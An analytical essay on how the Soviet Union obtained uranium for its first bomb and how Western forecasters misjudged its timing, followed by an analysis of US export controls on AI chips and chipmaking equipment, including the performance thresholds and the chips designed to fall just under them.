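Estimates of the total uranium taken from Germany seem to disagree, mainly because some give the weight of uranium compounds and others the weight of the metal they contain. Kurchatov reported in 1946 that the searchers had brought back 300 tonnes of uranium oxide and other compounds. Chernyshev adds 35 tonnes of uranium metal and estimates that the Soviet Union could extract 150 to 200 tonnes of metal from what it had taken. An official report to Stalin in January 1946 gave 220 tonnes, counted as metal, for Germany and Czechoslovakia together. Subtracting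 the 24.7 tonnes from Czechoslovakia leaves about 195 tonnes from Germany, which is within Chernyshev's range. The 300 tonnes and the 195 tonnes are therefore probably two measures of much the same material.

Small amounts kept turning up. On 9 August 1949, 20 days before the Soviet bomb test, German workers clearing a disused salt mine found 15 more barrels. They held about 3.5 tonnes of yellow powder that was up to 65% uranium.

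### Jáchymov and the secret agreement

The German barrels held enough uranium to fill a reactor but not to keep it supplied with fresh fuel, so the Soviet Union needed mines. Popular accounts say it "found" uranium in central Europe after the war, which suggests that geologists discovered ore where nobody had looked before.

Jáchymov, a Czechoslovak town called Joachimsthal in German, was one of the most famous sources of uranium in the world. The Curies had used its ore in their experiments. Zeman recounts in *Czech Uranium and Stalin's Bomb* that the town completed a Radium Palace Hotel shortly before the First World War for patients bathing in the radioactive water, and that visitors between the wars could buy radium soap and radium beer. Jáchymov lies in the Ore Mountains, where people had mined silver and other metals for centuries. The border with Saxony runs along the range, and in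 1945 the Red Army held both sides of it.

Soviet officials inspected Jáchymov in August 1945. They found about 16 tonnes of rich ore and concentrate in the stores, containing some 6 tonnes of uranium, and asked for permission to negotiate its purchase. By mid-October they had received 37 tonnes of uranium products, containing 24.7 tonnes of uranium, and sent them by truck through Dresden to Moscow. In a few weeks the Soviet Union had obtained more uranium from Czechoslovak stocks than its own mines produced all year.

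The Soviet government also wanted all of the mine's future output. On 6 October its trade attaché in Prague asked the prime minister, Zdeněk Fierlinger, whether Soviet specialists would lead the mining and whether the Soviet Union could be sure of getting all the ore. President Edvard Beneš objected only to giving up the whole output. Fierlinger assured him that Moscow would see the deliveries as a matter of trust between allies, and added that this could help to move the border in Czechoslovakia's favour, but the border did not change.

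The Soviet and Czechoslovak governments signed a secret agreement on 23 November 1945. It made the Soviet Union the sole long-term buyer of Czechoslovak uranium, at a "reasonable" price that covered production costs plus a normal profit. The text referred to ores containing "radium and other radioactive elements" and never mentioned uranium.

Zeman thinks the Soviet side may have copied the Belgian agreement of 1944, which its spies knew about. The Trust bought from a mining company that ran its own mine, whereas the Soviet Union gained a say in how fast the Czechoslovak mine grew as well as a right to buy its output. The Soviet Union had first proposed a joint company, but the Czechoslovak government rejected this because it was nationalising its industry. Instead, the agreement created a permanent commission with two members from each country and reserved the post of technical director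 for a Soviet appointee.

Czechoslovakia was also an easier seller than Belgium or South Africa. Its ministers did not know how short of uranium the Soviet project was, so they did not know how much they could ask for. One deputy prime minister insisted on an adequate price but probably confused uranium with radium, since he told his colleagues what doctors had said about radium as a medicine.

Secrecy caused trouble in Prague, as it did in Brussels. In January 1946 the foreign minister, Jan Masaryk, told the United Nations that he hoped no Czechoslovak uranium would ever be used for mass destruction. Fierlinger telegraphed that the government must show "the utmost reserve" because of its secret obligations to the Soviet Union, and Masaryk offered to resign. A year later Washington knew about the agreement and how Jáchymov was mined and guarded, but it could not stop the deliveries.

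Jáchymov needed many more workers than the district had, particularly because Czechoslovakia was expelling its German population. The Soviet Union sent German prisoners of war, who made up 3,563 of the mine's 7,966 employees in 1948. After the Communist takeover that February, the Czechoslovak government began sending convicts from its own prisons. The first 209 arrived in March 1949, and by January 1950 there were 3,980, of whom about 42% were political prisoners.

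The mine was inefficient despite all this effort. In September 1947 a party official reported that it had met only 60% of its August extraction target. The Czechoslovak and Soviet managers ran separate administrations, and they could not agree how much of their 1948 spending had gone to production and how much to investment. Nobody at the time could have worked out what a kilogram of Jáchymov uranium cost, but the Soviet Union kept buying it.

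### Wismut

The Soviet Union could mine uranium in Saxony without bargaining with a government. It set up a department on 14 September 1945 to search for uranium around Schneeberg and Johanngeorgenstadt, and the first tonnes were mined at Johanngeorgenstadt and Oberschlema in April 1946, according to the chronology of Wismut, the company that grew out of this work. Output for 1946 was 17.2 tonnes.

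In August 1945 nobody knew that Saxony had the richest uranium deposits in Europe. Soviet geologists discovered them, though they were searching in old mining towns a short distance from Jáchymov, which was already the most famous uranium mine on the continent.

In July 1946 the Soviet Union created a mining administration in the Saxon town of Aue, with its headquarters in Moscow. In May 1947 it took ownership of German mining companies as war reparations, so it did not have to buy the mines. That July it registered the business as a Soviet joint-stock company called Wismut. The name is German for the metal bismuth and did not reveal that the company mined uranium. Soviet staff held every senior post until 1953.

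Wismut expanded mainly by adding workers. By 1950 it had 198,000 German workers, about 25 times the workforce at Jáchymov in 1948. Until 1949 the authorities drafted many of them. Unlike the Soviet and Czechoslovak mines, Wismut did not use convicts, but most of its recruits had never worked underground. They had so little equipment that they mined much as people had centuries earlier, and many died in accidents. Security stayed strict after the drafting ended. Between 1951 and 1953 the authorities deported 73 miners on charges of spying and sabotage to the Soviet Union, where they were executed.

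A private company could not have run its mines like this for long, because it would have had to attract workers with wages and safer conditions. It would probably also have left the thinner veins unmined. Groves's forecast about production costs had concerned ore inside Soviet borders, but in Saxony and Bohemia the Soviet Union had better ore and disregarded most costs.

Bulgaria was a smaller source. In January 1945, Soviet leaders were already considering a promising deposit there, which they planned to mine through a joint Soviet-Bulgarian company. Bukharin (1996), in *Analysis of the Size and Quality of Uranium Inventories in Russia*, puts Bulgaria's total production up to the early 1990s at about 25,000 tonnes. Bulgarian uranium can have contributed little to the first bomb, since Chernyshev names only Germany and Czechoslovakia as sources of the foreign uranium obtained by 1949.

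### What the first reactors needed

The table gives the amounts for the first four years, converted to uranium content where possible. The 1946 figure covers only Saxony, although Soviet and Czechoslovak mines were also working that year.

| Year | Where the uranium came from | Tonnes | Who gives the figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1943 | United States, through Lend-Lease | About 0.3, mostly compounds | Oleynikov |
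| 1944 | Soviet mines | 2 | Chernyshev |
| 1945 | Soviet mines | 14.6 or 7 | НП «Висмутяне»; Chernyshev |
| 1945 | Stocks captured in Germany | About 195 | Calculated from the report to Stalin |
| 1945 | Jáchymov's stocks | 24.7 | НП «Висмутяне» |
| 1946 | New mining in Saxony | 17.2 | Wismut |

Kurchatov's first reactor, the experimental F-1, started up in Moscow on 25 December 1946. Oleynikov says it held 46 tonnes of uranium, while Kovalchuk and colleagues say nearly 50. Chernyshev's breakdown explains the difference. The reactor contained 34.8 tonnes of uranium metal and 12.9 tonnes of uranium dioxide, 47.7 tonnes in total. The dioxide is about 88% uranium, so the uranium alone weighed about 46 tonnes.

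The first production reactor, known as A, was in the Urals and held 150 tonnes of uranium. Chernyshev dates its start to 19 June 1948 and Bukharin to 1949. Chernyshev also reports that the operators sent the first batch of used fuel to the plutonium plant on 22 December 1948. If so, the earlier start date must be right.

The two reactors together needed about 196 tonnes. The stocks from Germany and Jáchymov came to 220 tonnes, enough to fill both, before any losses in refining. Soviet mines produced at most 14.6 tonnes in 1945, about 7% of what the reactors needed. Saxony's output for 1946 would have filled about a ninth of reactor A.

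According to the company's chronology, the first Soviet bomb nevertheless used Wismut uranium from the Ore Mountains. This is possible, because Wismut had been mining for two years when reactor A started, and a refinery may well have mixed uranium from several sources. But Oleynikov concludes that the uranium seized before the autumn of 1945 was initially enough for both reactors, and the quantities support his conclusion. The bomb of August 1949 probably depended more on uranium that Germany had stored in barrels during the war than on uranium mined under Soviet management afterward.

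New mining mattered more once reactor A needed fresh fuel. According to Chernyshev, the Soviet Union's accumulated uranium in 1949 was 25% of America's, but its supply for that year was already 86% of America's.

The Soviet Union depended on its neighbours for uranium for decades. *Uranium production in Eastern Europe and its environmental impact*, a survey by the US Oak Ridge National Laboratory, attributes to Eastern Europe about 330,000 of the 490,000 tonnes that the Soviet Union obtained in total, or two thirds. Bukharin's figures for the individual countries add up to about 365,000 tonnes out of 660,000, or 55%. The two sources are fairly close on Eastern Europe and disagree mainly about the Soviet Union's own mines, which Bukharin thinks produced 295,000 tonnes, whereas the Oak Ridge totals imply only 160,000.

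### Why 150 tonnes became 216,000

In 1945 Soviet geologists estimated that Saxony had about 150 tonnes of uranium, enough to fill reactor A once. Wismut eventually delivered about 216,000 tonnes, more than 1,400 times as much. In 1967, its best year, it produced 7,110 tonnes, or 47 times the original estimate.

Even careful geologists could have arrived at a low figure in 1945, because an estimate of reserves usually covers only ore that someone has measured or can reasonably infer from measurements nearby. Uranium in the Ore Mountains occurs in narrow, irregular veins, and geologists cannot count a vein until a tunnel or borehole reaches it. Earlier miners had mostly dug their tunnels to follow other metals, so the low figure reflected limited exploration for uranium as much as the amount in the ground.

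A mining engineer called Malinovsky assessed Schmiedeberg, a uranium mine in Silesia that Soviet troops had reached in 1945. He concluded that it was unlikely to become a source of concentrate, but added that further exploratory tunnels might turn up new pockets of ore. His first conclusion was about the ore he could see, but anyone who read only that part would have taken it for a judgement about the whole deposit.

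Reserves also depend on what the buyer is willing to pay. Laverov and colleagues sort Soviet uranium by how certain geologists are that it exists and by what it would cost to produce: under $80 a kilogram, $80 to $130, or more than $130. The 1945 estimate could hardly have allowed for an employer putting nearly 200,000 people to work in the mines.

The comparison is somewhat unfair to the 1945 estimate, though. Soviet geologists extended their search from the Ore Mountains to other parts of Saxony and to neighbouring Thuringia, so the 216,000 tonnes came from a larger area than the 150-tonne estimate covered, and took more than 40 years to mine. Someone trying to predict the date of the first Soviet bomb needed to know how much uranium Saxony could deliver in the next three or four years, rather than by 1990, and the number of available miners was a better guide to that than the size of the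 reserves.

A Soviet search for uranium in Central Asia in 1943 and 1944 found no new deposits. By 1950 geologists had found more deposits there, in Ukraine and in the northern Caucasus, but these were limited. Laverov and colleagues put the total resources of the Central Asian district that includes Taboshar at 20,000 tonnes, less than a tenth of what Wismut delivered, and those of the Caucasus district at about 5,000. Groves had been right that Soviet ore was poor. According to Mellor, the Soviet Union first found a rich and secure deposit on its own territory in 1963, in Siberia, and began mining it on an industrial scale in 1968.

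## Measuring how far the uranium shortage delayed the Soviet bomb

The historian Gordin, in *How Long Until Armageddon?*, judges that the Western hold on uranium "significantly hampered" the Soviet project. He names the uranium shortage, run-down heavy industry and the needs of the civilian economy as the main obstacles. Physics was less of an obstacle, since Soviet scientists had begun working it out in the middle of the war. Steury (2005), in *How the CIA Missed Stalin's Bomb*, agrees that the lack of rich ore was a real handicap. Neither historian estimates how long the delay lasted.

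### What the programme was waiting for

The evidence that uranium supply limited the project's speed is strongest for the war years, when Kurchatov had almost no uranium on which to test his theoretical work. But the New York Review of Books notes that the project did not have the status of a crash programme, and according to Time it stayed on a laboratory scale until the war ended. Beria and the security services took it over in the summer of 1945, after the American test in New Mexico, according to the Historical Association. With more uranium in 1944, Kurchatov could have built an experimental reactor sooner, but it is doubtful that Stalin would have paid for the factories needed next.

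By January 1946 the stocks from Germany and Czechoslovakia were enough to fill the first two Soviet reactors, but the experimental reactor, F-1, did not start until that December, and the production reactor, A, not until June 1948. For much of that time the project had the uranium but not enough of it as pure metal, and it had no production reactor to put it in. Extra ore would not have helped while the production reactor had no site. In November 1945 Kurchatov was still urging Beria to move the planned plutonium plant to a lakeside site, because steam from cooling towers at the original site would have revealed its location. Bukharin's *The Cold War Atomic Intelligence Game, 1945–70* dates the start of construction at the lakeside site to 1946–47.

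The American schedule offers a rough comparison. The United States took about 31 and a half months to go from its first reactor, in December 1942, to its first test, in July 1945. The Soviet Union took 32 months to go from its first reactor, F-1, to its first test. So if the uranium shortage slowed the Soviet project after December 1946, it did not make it much slower than the American one. Without the shortage, the Soviet project might have gone faster, because its scientists had advantages that the Americans had lacked: reports from spies inside the American project and the certainty that a bomb would work.

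Once reactor A had its fuel in June 1948, more ore could have sped up the first bomb only if a second production reactor had been ready to use it.

### How much of the shortage the Trust caused

Some of the delay had nothing to do with the Trust. The German invasion of June 1941 stopped Soviet nuclear research, as Physics Today notes, and Stalin did not revive it until the autumn of 1942. The Soviet search for new deposits also started late, in 1943. An earlier search might have produced some ore, but probably not rich ore, which Soviet geologists took another twenty years to find at home.

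The Trust's purchases could delay the Soviet bomb only by taking ore that the Soviet Union would otherwise have obtained. The Congo mine was closed until the buyers helped reopen it. The United States wanted the ore for its own bombs and would have tried to buy it even without a policy of denial. It is also hard to imagine Belgium, which British and American armies had just liberated, selling uranium to Moscow in 1945 or 1946.

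The American raid on Stassfurt, in which the Trust had no part, probably denied the Soviet Union more uranium. Soviet search teams would otherwise very likely have found the roughly 1,000 tonnes of uranium compounds there. If these were as rich as the material the teams did find, they held more than 500 tonnes of uranium, enough to fill reactor A at least three times.

The United States also restricted equipment. In April 1946 it put vacuum pumps on its export control list, which stopped an order from the Soviet trading organisation in New York. Its occupation authorities in Germany later stopped shipments of pumps and heat-resistant steel to the Soviet zone. In *Chasing Bitterfeld Calcium*, a memoir of his work in American atomic intelligence, Lowenhaupt doubts that anyone can say how much these restrictions slowed the Soviet programme, "if at all". But he is sure that they made Soviet-bloc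 industries quickly learn to manufacture a wider range of goods.

To show that the Trust delayed the bomb, a historian would have to identify ore that the Soviet Union could have bought if the Trust had not existed, and work out when it would have arrived. They would also have to show that the Soviet uranium works stood idle for lack of ore, and that the reactor, the plutonium plant and the bomb design would have been ready for the extra metal. Factory records could show whether the works stood idle, but historians would have to judge what Belgium would have done without the Trust. Without that evidence, any figure in months or years would be a guess. The Trust's purchases probably caused little delay before 1949, and less than the Stassfurt raid did.

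### Forecasts by the people who held the ore

The monopoly also affected what its owners believed. Gordin recounts three forecasts of the Soviet bomb that Groves made in the autumn of 1945, less than four years before the first Soviet test. In September he told the War Department that the Soviet Union would need three years for the science. He expected the industrial problems to take five years with a major effort, or the work to take seven to ten at a normal peacetime pace. In October he told a House committee that another country would need 5 to 20 years, depending on how hard it tried and how much secrecy it gave up. In November he told a Senate committee that the Soviet Union, working in complete secrecy, would probably need 15 to 20 years, and more likely 20.

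Other forecasters expected the bomb sooner. In 1946, the physicists Hans Bethe and Frederick Seitz published an estimate of five years. *The Principal Uncertainty* (Houghton 2013) describes a shorter estimate from the Franck committee, a group of scientists at the Manhattan Project's Chicago laboratory.

| Forecaster | Date of forecast | When the Soviet bomb would come | Main basis |
|---|---|---|---|
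| Franck committee | June 1945 | Mid-1948 to mid-1949, at most | What Soviet scientists knew and could do |
| Bethe and Seitz | 1946 | About 1951 | Incentives, talent, technology, starting point and access to uranium |
| The CIA's predecessor | October 1946 | 1950 to 1953 | General Soviet capabilities and American experience |
| CIA | July 1948 | Mid-1950 at the earliest, mid-1953 most probably | American, British and Canadian experience |
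| British Joint Intelligence Committee | July 1948 | January 1951 | Mainly the uranium shortage |

Only the British forecast in the table rested mainly on uranium. Groves usually talked about industry, though the uranium monopoly gave him another reason for confidence. In June 1945, the heads of the companies that built the American plants gave him their opinions of Soviet factories. The president of DuPont, which built the Hanford reactors, thought the Soviet Union would need at least four or five years to build such a plant, even with the basic plans. A Union Carbide executive estimated that copying his company's uranium separation plant would take at least ten years. Houghton (2014), in *(W)Archives*, calls Groves's reasoning mirror-imaging, meaning that he assumed the Soviet Union would have to do everything the American way.

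Gordin observes that people who knew more secrets tended to forecast later dates for the Soviet bomb. Arthur Compton, who had directed the Chicago laboratory, said in 1948 that it was at least four years away and he would not be surprised if it took until 1970. Oppenheimer wrote that year that the Soviet Union would not have one "for a long time to come", and later admitted this was a bad guess.

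Gordin attributes Groves's longer estimate partly to the ore. Groves knew, as most outsiders did not, that the Trust had cornered most of the known supply. But he had also watched tens of thousands of people struggle to build the plants, so it is impossible to tell how many of the extra years in his estimate came from the uranium. He knew best how much ore the Trust had, which was a poor measure of how much the Soviet Union could find. Secrecy made the mistake harder to correct, because outside geologists never heard his argument and so could not challenge it.

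Not all the outsiders underestimated Soviet progress, as Gordin's account suggests. According to Houghton, the chemist Irving Langmuir told the Senate in November 1945 that the Soviet Union would need only three years. It took about nine months longer. The physicists whose estimates came close did not necessarily understand the Soviet economy better than Groves did. Gordin thinks Groves was right about the industrial obstacles but failed to allow for Stalin, who could strip factories from eastern Europe and put the bomb ahead of his own population's needs.

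### Calcium from Bitterfeld

American and British intelligence could see very little inside the Soviet Union. Soviet officials gave uranium code names such as lead, tar and bismuth, and left the cities that made bomb material off the maps, according to Bukharin. East Germany was easier to watch. In December 1946 a chemical engineer reported in Berlin that a former I. G. Farben plant at Bitterfeld had begun making 500 kg of calcium metal a day for the Soviet Union.

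Calcium can turn uranium fluoride into uranium metal by removing the fluorine. By mid-January 1947 Lowenhaupt's unit knew that the Soviet Union wanted 30 tons a month of exceptionally pure, distilled calcium. American firms made only three to five tons a year for all non-atomic uses. The Soviet specification allowed less than one part per million of boron, which absorbs neutrons and can stop a chain reaction. Such a strict limit made little sense unless the metal was for a reactor.

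Other reports also indicated that Elektrostal, a town near Moscow, had a factory making uranium metal in quantity. Lowenhaupt, in *On the Soviet Nuclear Scent*, recalls that in 1946 the British learned that a ten-ton wagon of uranium ore was leaving the Jáchymov area for Elektrostal every ten days. In 1947 the CIA obtained a shipping document for three wagonloads of calcium going to the same town.

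Thirty tons of calcium a month was enough to make about 60 tons of uranium. Lowenhaupt's unit inferred from this in June 1947 that the Soviet Union was building two production reactors with a combined power of 500 megawatts. But the unit also had an estimate that Soviet ore supplies were 514 tons of uranium oxide in stock and 2,200 tons of uranium in the ground, which production at 60 tons a month would have used up in less than four years. Either the Soviet Union had ordered far too much calcium or the ore estimate was too low. The analysts trusted the ore estimate and concluded that the reactor project was too big for the available uranium, a judgment Lowenhaupt later called "hubris".

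They believed that the Soviet Union had made only enough metal to run a small pilot reactor, the stage the Americans had reached in December 1942. The Americans had taken 31 months to get from there to a bomb, so they added 31 months to June 1947 and got January 1950, which they described as the absolute lower limit for a Soviet bomb. In fact, the Soviet pilot reactor, F-1, had been running since Christmas Day 1946. Counting from that date gives early August 1949, about three weeks before the real test.

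Steury argues that American experience was a poor guide to the Soviet timetable. In this case the analysts got the timetable almost exactly right, perhaps by luck, but the starting date wrong. They had a clue to the right date. In February 1947 the Soviet customers sent Bitterfeld more realistic purity limits to replace some they had worked out from theory. They could do this because they now had a working reactor, but the analysts guessed that the Soviets had only tested a small mock-up.

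The two kinds of evidence still conflicted in mid-1949. The calcium delivered by then could have produced 1,500 tons of uranium metal, while the ore estimate allowed for 850 tons and at most 1,320. The analysts again relied on the ore estimate, and assumed one large graphite reactor instead of two. This did little harm to their forecast of the first bomb, which needed only one reactor of about 100 megawatts. It was less useful for predicting later Soviet reactor capacity, which was perhaps 700 to 800 megawatts by the mid-1950s.

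### Why the calcium did not change the forecast

The ore figures came from pre-war geological surveys and looked like hard science, whereas the calcium figures came from defectors and spies. Steury suggests that the analysts, mostly scientists, were not used to relying on such sources. After the test, Willard Machle, the CIA's head of scientific intelligence, complained that his colleagues had estimated the Soviet uranium supply entirely by "geologic reasoning".

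The forecasts also reflected a belief that the controls were working. A March 1948 report assumed that Western export restrictions had left Soviet atomic plants short of equipment. Steury thinks this confidence probably explains why the CIA moved its forecast towards 1953 during 1947 and 1948.

The division of intelligence work between agencies did not help. When Groves's intelligence unit moved to the CIA's predecessor in 1947, the Atomic Energy Commission, the civilian agency that had taken over the bomb project, kept the information on uranium deposits. By the end of that year the commission had its own intelligence division, which, according to Houghton, did not send the CIA information even when asked. He blames this kind of fragmentation for much of the failure. Jackson, Gallagher and colleagues, in *Book Review Roundtable*, are unconvinced, and put more weight on the difficulty of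 getting into the Soviet Union and on the exclusion of outside scientists. Poor access explains why nobody knew that F-1 was running, but it cannot explain the choice between ore and calcium, because the analysts already had the calcium figures.

By 1948 the British had an agent at Bitterfeld who supplied records of each box shipped. That spring British and American officers planned to have him slip boron into the calcium, which would have spoiled the uranium made with it. Then calcium distillation at Bitterfeld stopped for a year, apparently because the Soviet Union had opened its own plant. The agent feared discovery and refused to add the required dose, and the Soviet test ended the plan. On 20 September 1949, three weeks after that test, the CIA issued another report that gave mid-1953 as the probable date of the first Soviet bomb.

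### More uranium than the forecasters expected

The CIA had already begun to raise its estimates of Soviet uranium ore. In the *Estimate of the Status of the Russian Atomic Energy Project* (1948), its director told President Truman that Soviet reserves were larger than his analysts had thought. The analysts therefore expected the Soviet Union to build more bombs, but not to complete its first any sooner. They estimated that it would have at most 20 bombs in 1955 if it completed the first in 1953, or 50 if it completed the first in 1950.

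The forecast of July 1949 treated ore in much the same way. A State Department note explained that the Soviet Union could not have a bomb before mid-1951 if it used only reactors moderated by heavy water, a scarce form of water that slows neutrons. In that case, the stock of heavy water limited how soon the first bomb could be built. Uranium determined how many bombs would follow. The note predicted that the Soviet Union would exhaust the Saxon deposits in about a year and obtain a total of about 2,500 tons of uranium metal by 1957. Wismut alone produced about three times that amount in 1967, its best year.

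A later American estimate, held by the National Security Archive, tentatively put the Soviet stockpile at 100 bombs during 1953 and 200 by the end of 1955. The 1955 figure was four times the highest estimate Truman had received for that year.

Before the war, Soviet geologists had openly described some of the uranium deposits that the estimates missed. According to Time, D. B. Shimkin of Harvard searched the Russian geological literature after the war and found reports of uranium from Ukraine to far eastern Siberia. A reported deposit was not necessarily a working mine, but a library search could at least have shown how uncertain the estimates were.

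Gordin concludes that uranium is reasonably plentiful, and that governments discovered this only when they rushed to control it. Much of the new supply was poor ore, but Houghton points out that such ore can still supply a bomb programme, although refining it takes longer. Houghton reserves "high-grade" for ore with at least 50% uranium, a hundred times McKelvey's figure. Even the 1–2% ore he calls low-grade would therefore have been an excellent find for most prospectors.

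The United States also found that it had less reason to worry about its own supply. According to Time's summary, Congress's Joint Committee on Atomic Energy reported that plenty of ore was in sight. The armed forces could have as many bombs as they thought necessary, but only with several years' notice, because the mines still had to be opened and the mills built.

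## Choosing what to restrict in the chip supply chain

The Trust had only ore to control. The United States also tried to keep some equipment from the Soviet bomb programme, such as the vacuum pumps it restricted in 1946, but this was a minor part of the effort. A government that wants to limit a rival's AI computing has more options. It can refuse to sell finished chips, or the memory, design software, machines, parts or repair work that a chipmaker needs.

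The options differ in who has to cooperate, how soon a refusal to sell affects the rival, and how the rival can respond. The times in the table are rough because they depend on the size of the rival's stockpile.

| What to deny | Main suppliers | How soon it hurts | How the rival can respond |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finished AI chips | Nvidia and AMD, with TSMC as manufacturer | New supply stops at once, but installed chips work for years | Buy early, smuggle, rent computing abroad, buy weaker chips, make its own |
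| High-bandwidth memory | SK Hynix, Samsung, Micron | When stocks run out | Stockpile, make its own |
| Design software | Synopsys and Cadence (United States), Siemens EDA (German-owned) | Slowly, as installed versions age | Use old or pirated copies, write its own |
| Chipmaking machines | ASML; Applied Materials, Lam Research and KLA (United States); Tokyo Electron (Japan) | Over years, because existing plants keep running | Stockpile, get more out of older machines, build its own |
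| Parts for those machines | Zeiss (German optics) and many smaller firms | Months to years, as parts wear out | Store spares, strip other machines, find other makers |
| Servicing | The machine makers' engineers | Weeks to months | Train local engineers, hire the makers' former staff |

A chip is like reactor fuel, and a chipmaking machine is more like a mine. Losing access to chips affects a buyer immediately, because the computing power needed to keep up grows every year, whereas losing access to machines may go unnoticed for some time but makes it hard to expand production. If a government restricts only chips, its rival therefore has a reason to make its own and can still buy the machines to do so.

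Restricting parts and servicing fills some of that gap. Chipmaking machines need frequent adjustment, so withdrawing engineers can affect machines the rival already owns. American toolmakers pulled staff out of the Chinese memory maker YMTC within days of the October 2022 rules. Denying parts also hurts the rival's own machine builders, who often buy from the same suppliers. But valves, pumps and bearings have many makers and many innocent uses, so they are much harder to police than bus-sized lithography machines.

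Design software is hard to restrict because the rival already has copies. Its engineers still need updates and the data files that match a design to a particular foundry's process, so the effect of a restriction grows over time. In May 2025 the United States told the three main suppliers that they needed licences to sell to China, but it lifted the requirement in early July as part of a trade truce, leaving little time for the effect to grow.

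The Bureau of Industry and Security, the Commerce Department agency that runs most US export controls, explained its choices in *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023). The bureau said it had aimed at "key gateway items" that Chinese organisations needed and that nobody in China made. It conceded that the restrictions might give Chinese suppliers a chance to fill the gap. Any list based on this principle will need revising, because an item stops being a gateway once a Chinese firm can make it.

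Officials also defended giving exporters little warning. They argued that six months' notice of the 2022 rules would have let Chinese buyers acquire important machines and stockpile parts.

### From one machine to a long list

The first restriction blocked delivery of a single EUV machine, which SMIC had ordered from ASML in 2018. The Dutch government had granted an export licence but, under American pressure, did not renew it when it expired in mid-2019. The control was well placed because no Chinese plant had an EUV machine to copy, maintain or take apart.

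On 7 October 2022 the bureau went much further, requiring licences to send China advanced AI chips, parts for supercomputers, and equipment for plants making advanced chips. For processors, "advanced" meant roughly the 16 nm and 14 nm nodes or newer, and the rules set separate limits for two types of memory. Americans also needed a licence to help such plants, even if everything they handled was foreign, so the toolmakers sent their engineers home.

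Nvidia's chips are made in Taiwan, so an ordinary ban on American exports would not have covered most of them. But almost every advanced chip plant uses some American technology or software, so the US Bureau of Industry and Security relied on the foreign direct product rule, which extends US licensing to certain goods made abroad with that technology or software.

Jake Sullivan, the national security adviser, said it was no longer enough to stay a couple of generations ahead and the United States needed as large a lead as possible. In the terms used for uranium, the aim is still to keep a rival behind, but there is no stated lead that would be enough.

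Under the 2022 rule, an AI chip needed a licence only if it had a processing score of at least 4,800 and could exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes a second or more. Nvidia's A100 met both conditions, with a link of exactly 600. Nvidia then sold China the A800, which had the same processor but a 400-gigabyte link, and later sold a similarly modified version of its faster H100 as the H800. A slower link hampers training when thousands of chips work on one model, but engineers can partly work around it. A year after the rule, the bureau acknowledged that some chips it didn't cover were nearly as good for training AI models as those it did.

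The October 2023 revision dropped the link test and kept the score, now called total processing performance (TPP). It also restricted sales to more countries, and to Chinese companies' subsidiaries outside China.

### Working out a chip's score

The rule defines TPP as follows:

TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length of the operation

MacTOPS is how many trillion multiply-and-add steps the chip can perform per second. Each step multiplies two numbers and adds the result to a third, and the computation in AI models consists largely of such steps. Manufacturers count each step as two operations, which is why the formula includes a 2. The speed on a datasheet usually includes this doubling, so anyone checking a chip can multiply the advertised speed by the bit length. If the chip handles numbers of several lengths, the highest score counts.

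Advertised chip speeds can overstate TPP. Many AI chips can skip some of the work if half the numbers in a block are zero, a feature called sparsity, and manufacturers often advertise the doubled speed that results. TPP uses the "dense" speed, with no skipping.

Nvidia lists the A100 at 312 trillion operations a second for 16-bit numbers, or 624 trillion with sparsity. Using the figure without sparsity, its TPP is 312 × 16 = 4,992, which is 4% above the threshold. The 8-bit calculation gives the same TPP because the chip processes 8-bit numbers twice as fast as 16-bit ones.

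Nvidia's datasheet lists the H200 at 1,979 trillion operations a second for 16-bit numbers, but this is with sparsity, according to a footnote (Nvidia, 2023). The dense speed is half that, about 989.5 trillion, so the TPP is about 15,832, rather than the 31,664 someone would get if they missed the footnote.

Nvidia made the H20 for the Chinese market after the 2023 revision. The usual figure for its dense 16-bit speed is 148 trillion operations a second, which gives a TPP of 2,368.

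| Chip | Dense 16-bit speed (trillion operations a second) | TPP | Compared with 4,800 | Memory bandwidth (terabytes a second) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A100 (80 GB, SXM version) | 312 | 4,992 | 4% above | 2.0 |
| H20 | 148 | 2,368 | 51% below | 4.0 |
| H200 | 989.5 | 15,832 | 3.3 times as high | 4.8 |

### Designing a chip to fit under the limit

Since the A100 was only 4% over, Nvidia could have slowed it slightly and slipped under 4,800. A seller could also have split one powerful chip into several small ones, each below the threshold, and let the customer join them up again. The bureau foresaw this and added a second measure, performance density, which is TPP divided by the area of the chip in square millimetres. (The area counts only parts made with the transistor designs used at newer nodes.)

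The 2023 rule used the two measures to sort data-centre chips into tiers. A chip was in the top tier if its TPP was at least 4,800, or if its TPP was at least 1,600 and its density at least 5.92. Sales of these to China faced a presumption of denial, meaning that officials would normally refuse a licence. Two kinds of chip fell into a lower tier:

- those with a TPP from 2,400 up to 4,800 and a density from 1.6 up to 5.92
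- those with a TPP of at least 1,600 and a density from 3.2 up to 5.92

Exporters could send lower-tier chips to China without a licence if they notified the bureau and it raised no objection within 25 days.

An A100 measures 826 square millimetres, so slowing it to a TPP of 4,799 would have given it a density of about 5.8. That would have moved it from the top tier to the lower one, where the bureau could still object.

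The H20 avoided both tiers. Its TPP of 2,368 was 1.3% below 2,400. Its chip measures about 814 square millimetres, so its density was about 2.9, below the limit of 3.2. With the same TPP, a chip under 740 square millimetres would have exceeded that limit. The H20 uses about as much silicon as the H200 but has 15% of its TPP. Nvidia could still design to the limit, but the density rule made it use a large piece of advanced silicon for each weak chip.

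The rule separately exempted gaming chips and others not designed or marketed for data centres, as long as their TPP was below 4,800. Nvidia's best gaming card, the RTX 4090, had a TPP of about 5,285, so Nvidia sold a slower version in China, the RTX 4090 D, with a TPP of about 4,700.

The H20 also showed that the bureau had left memory speed out of its score. When an AI model writes text, the chip has to read through the model's stored numbers again for each new word or piece of a word, so the speed of the memory often matters more than the speed of the processor. An H20 can read a 70-gigabyte model about 57 times a second, and an A100 about 29 times. By TPP the H20 is less than half as powerful as the A100, yet it can write text nearly twice as fast. Memory speed matters less when training a new model, which keeps the processor much busier.

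Any fixed threshold encourages sellers to design chips right up to it, because they lose nothing by doing so. The government can add more measures, as it did, but sellers can learn from each one which feature to cut and which to leave alone.

### The machines that stayed on sale

The controls on chips rested on the assumption that China could not simply make its own. That depended on its access to chipmaking machines, and the rules on those were looser.

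Most of the world's chips do not need the newest equipment. Plants use immersion DUV machines to make ordinary chips for cars, phones and household appliances, and the bureau had said it did not mean to affect these older generations of chip. China was one of ASML's biggest customers, so a complete ban would have cost allied companies a great deal of business in goods no government was trying to restrict.

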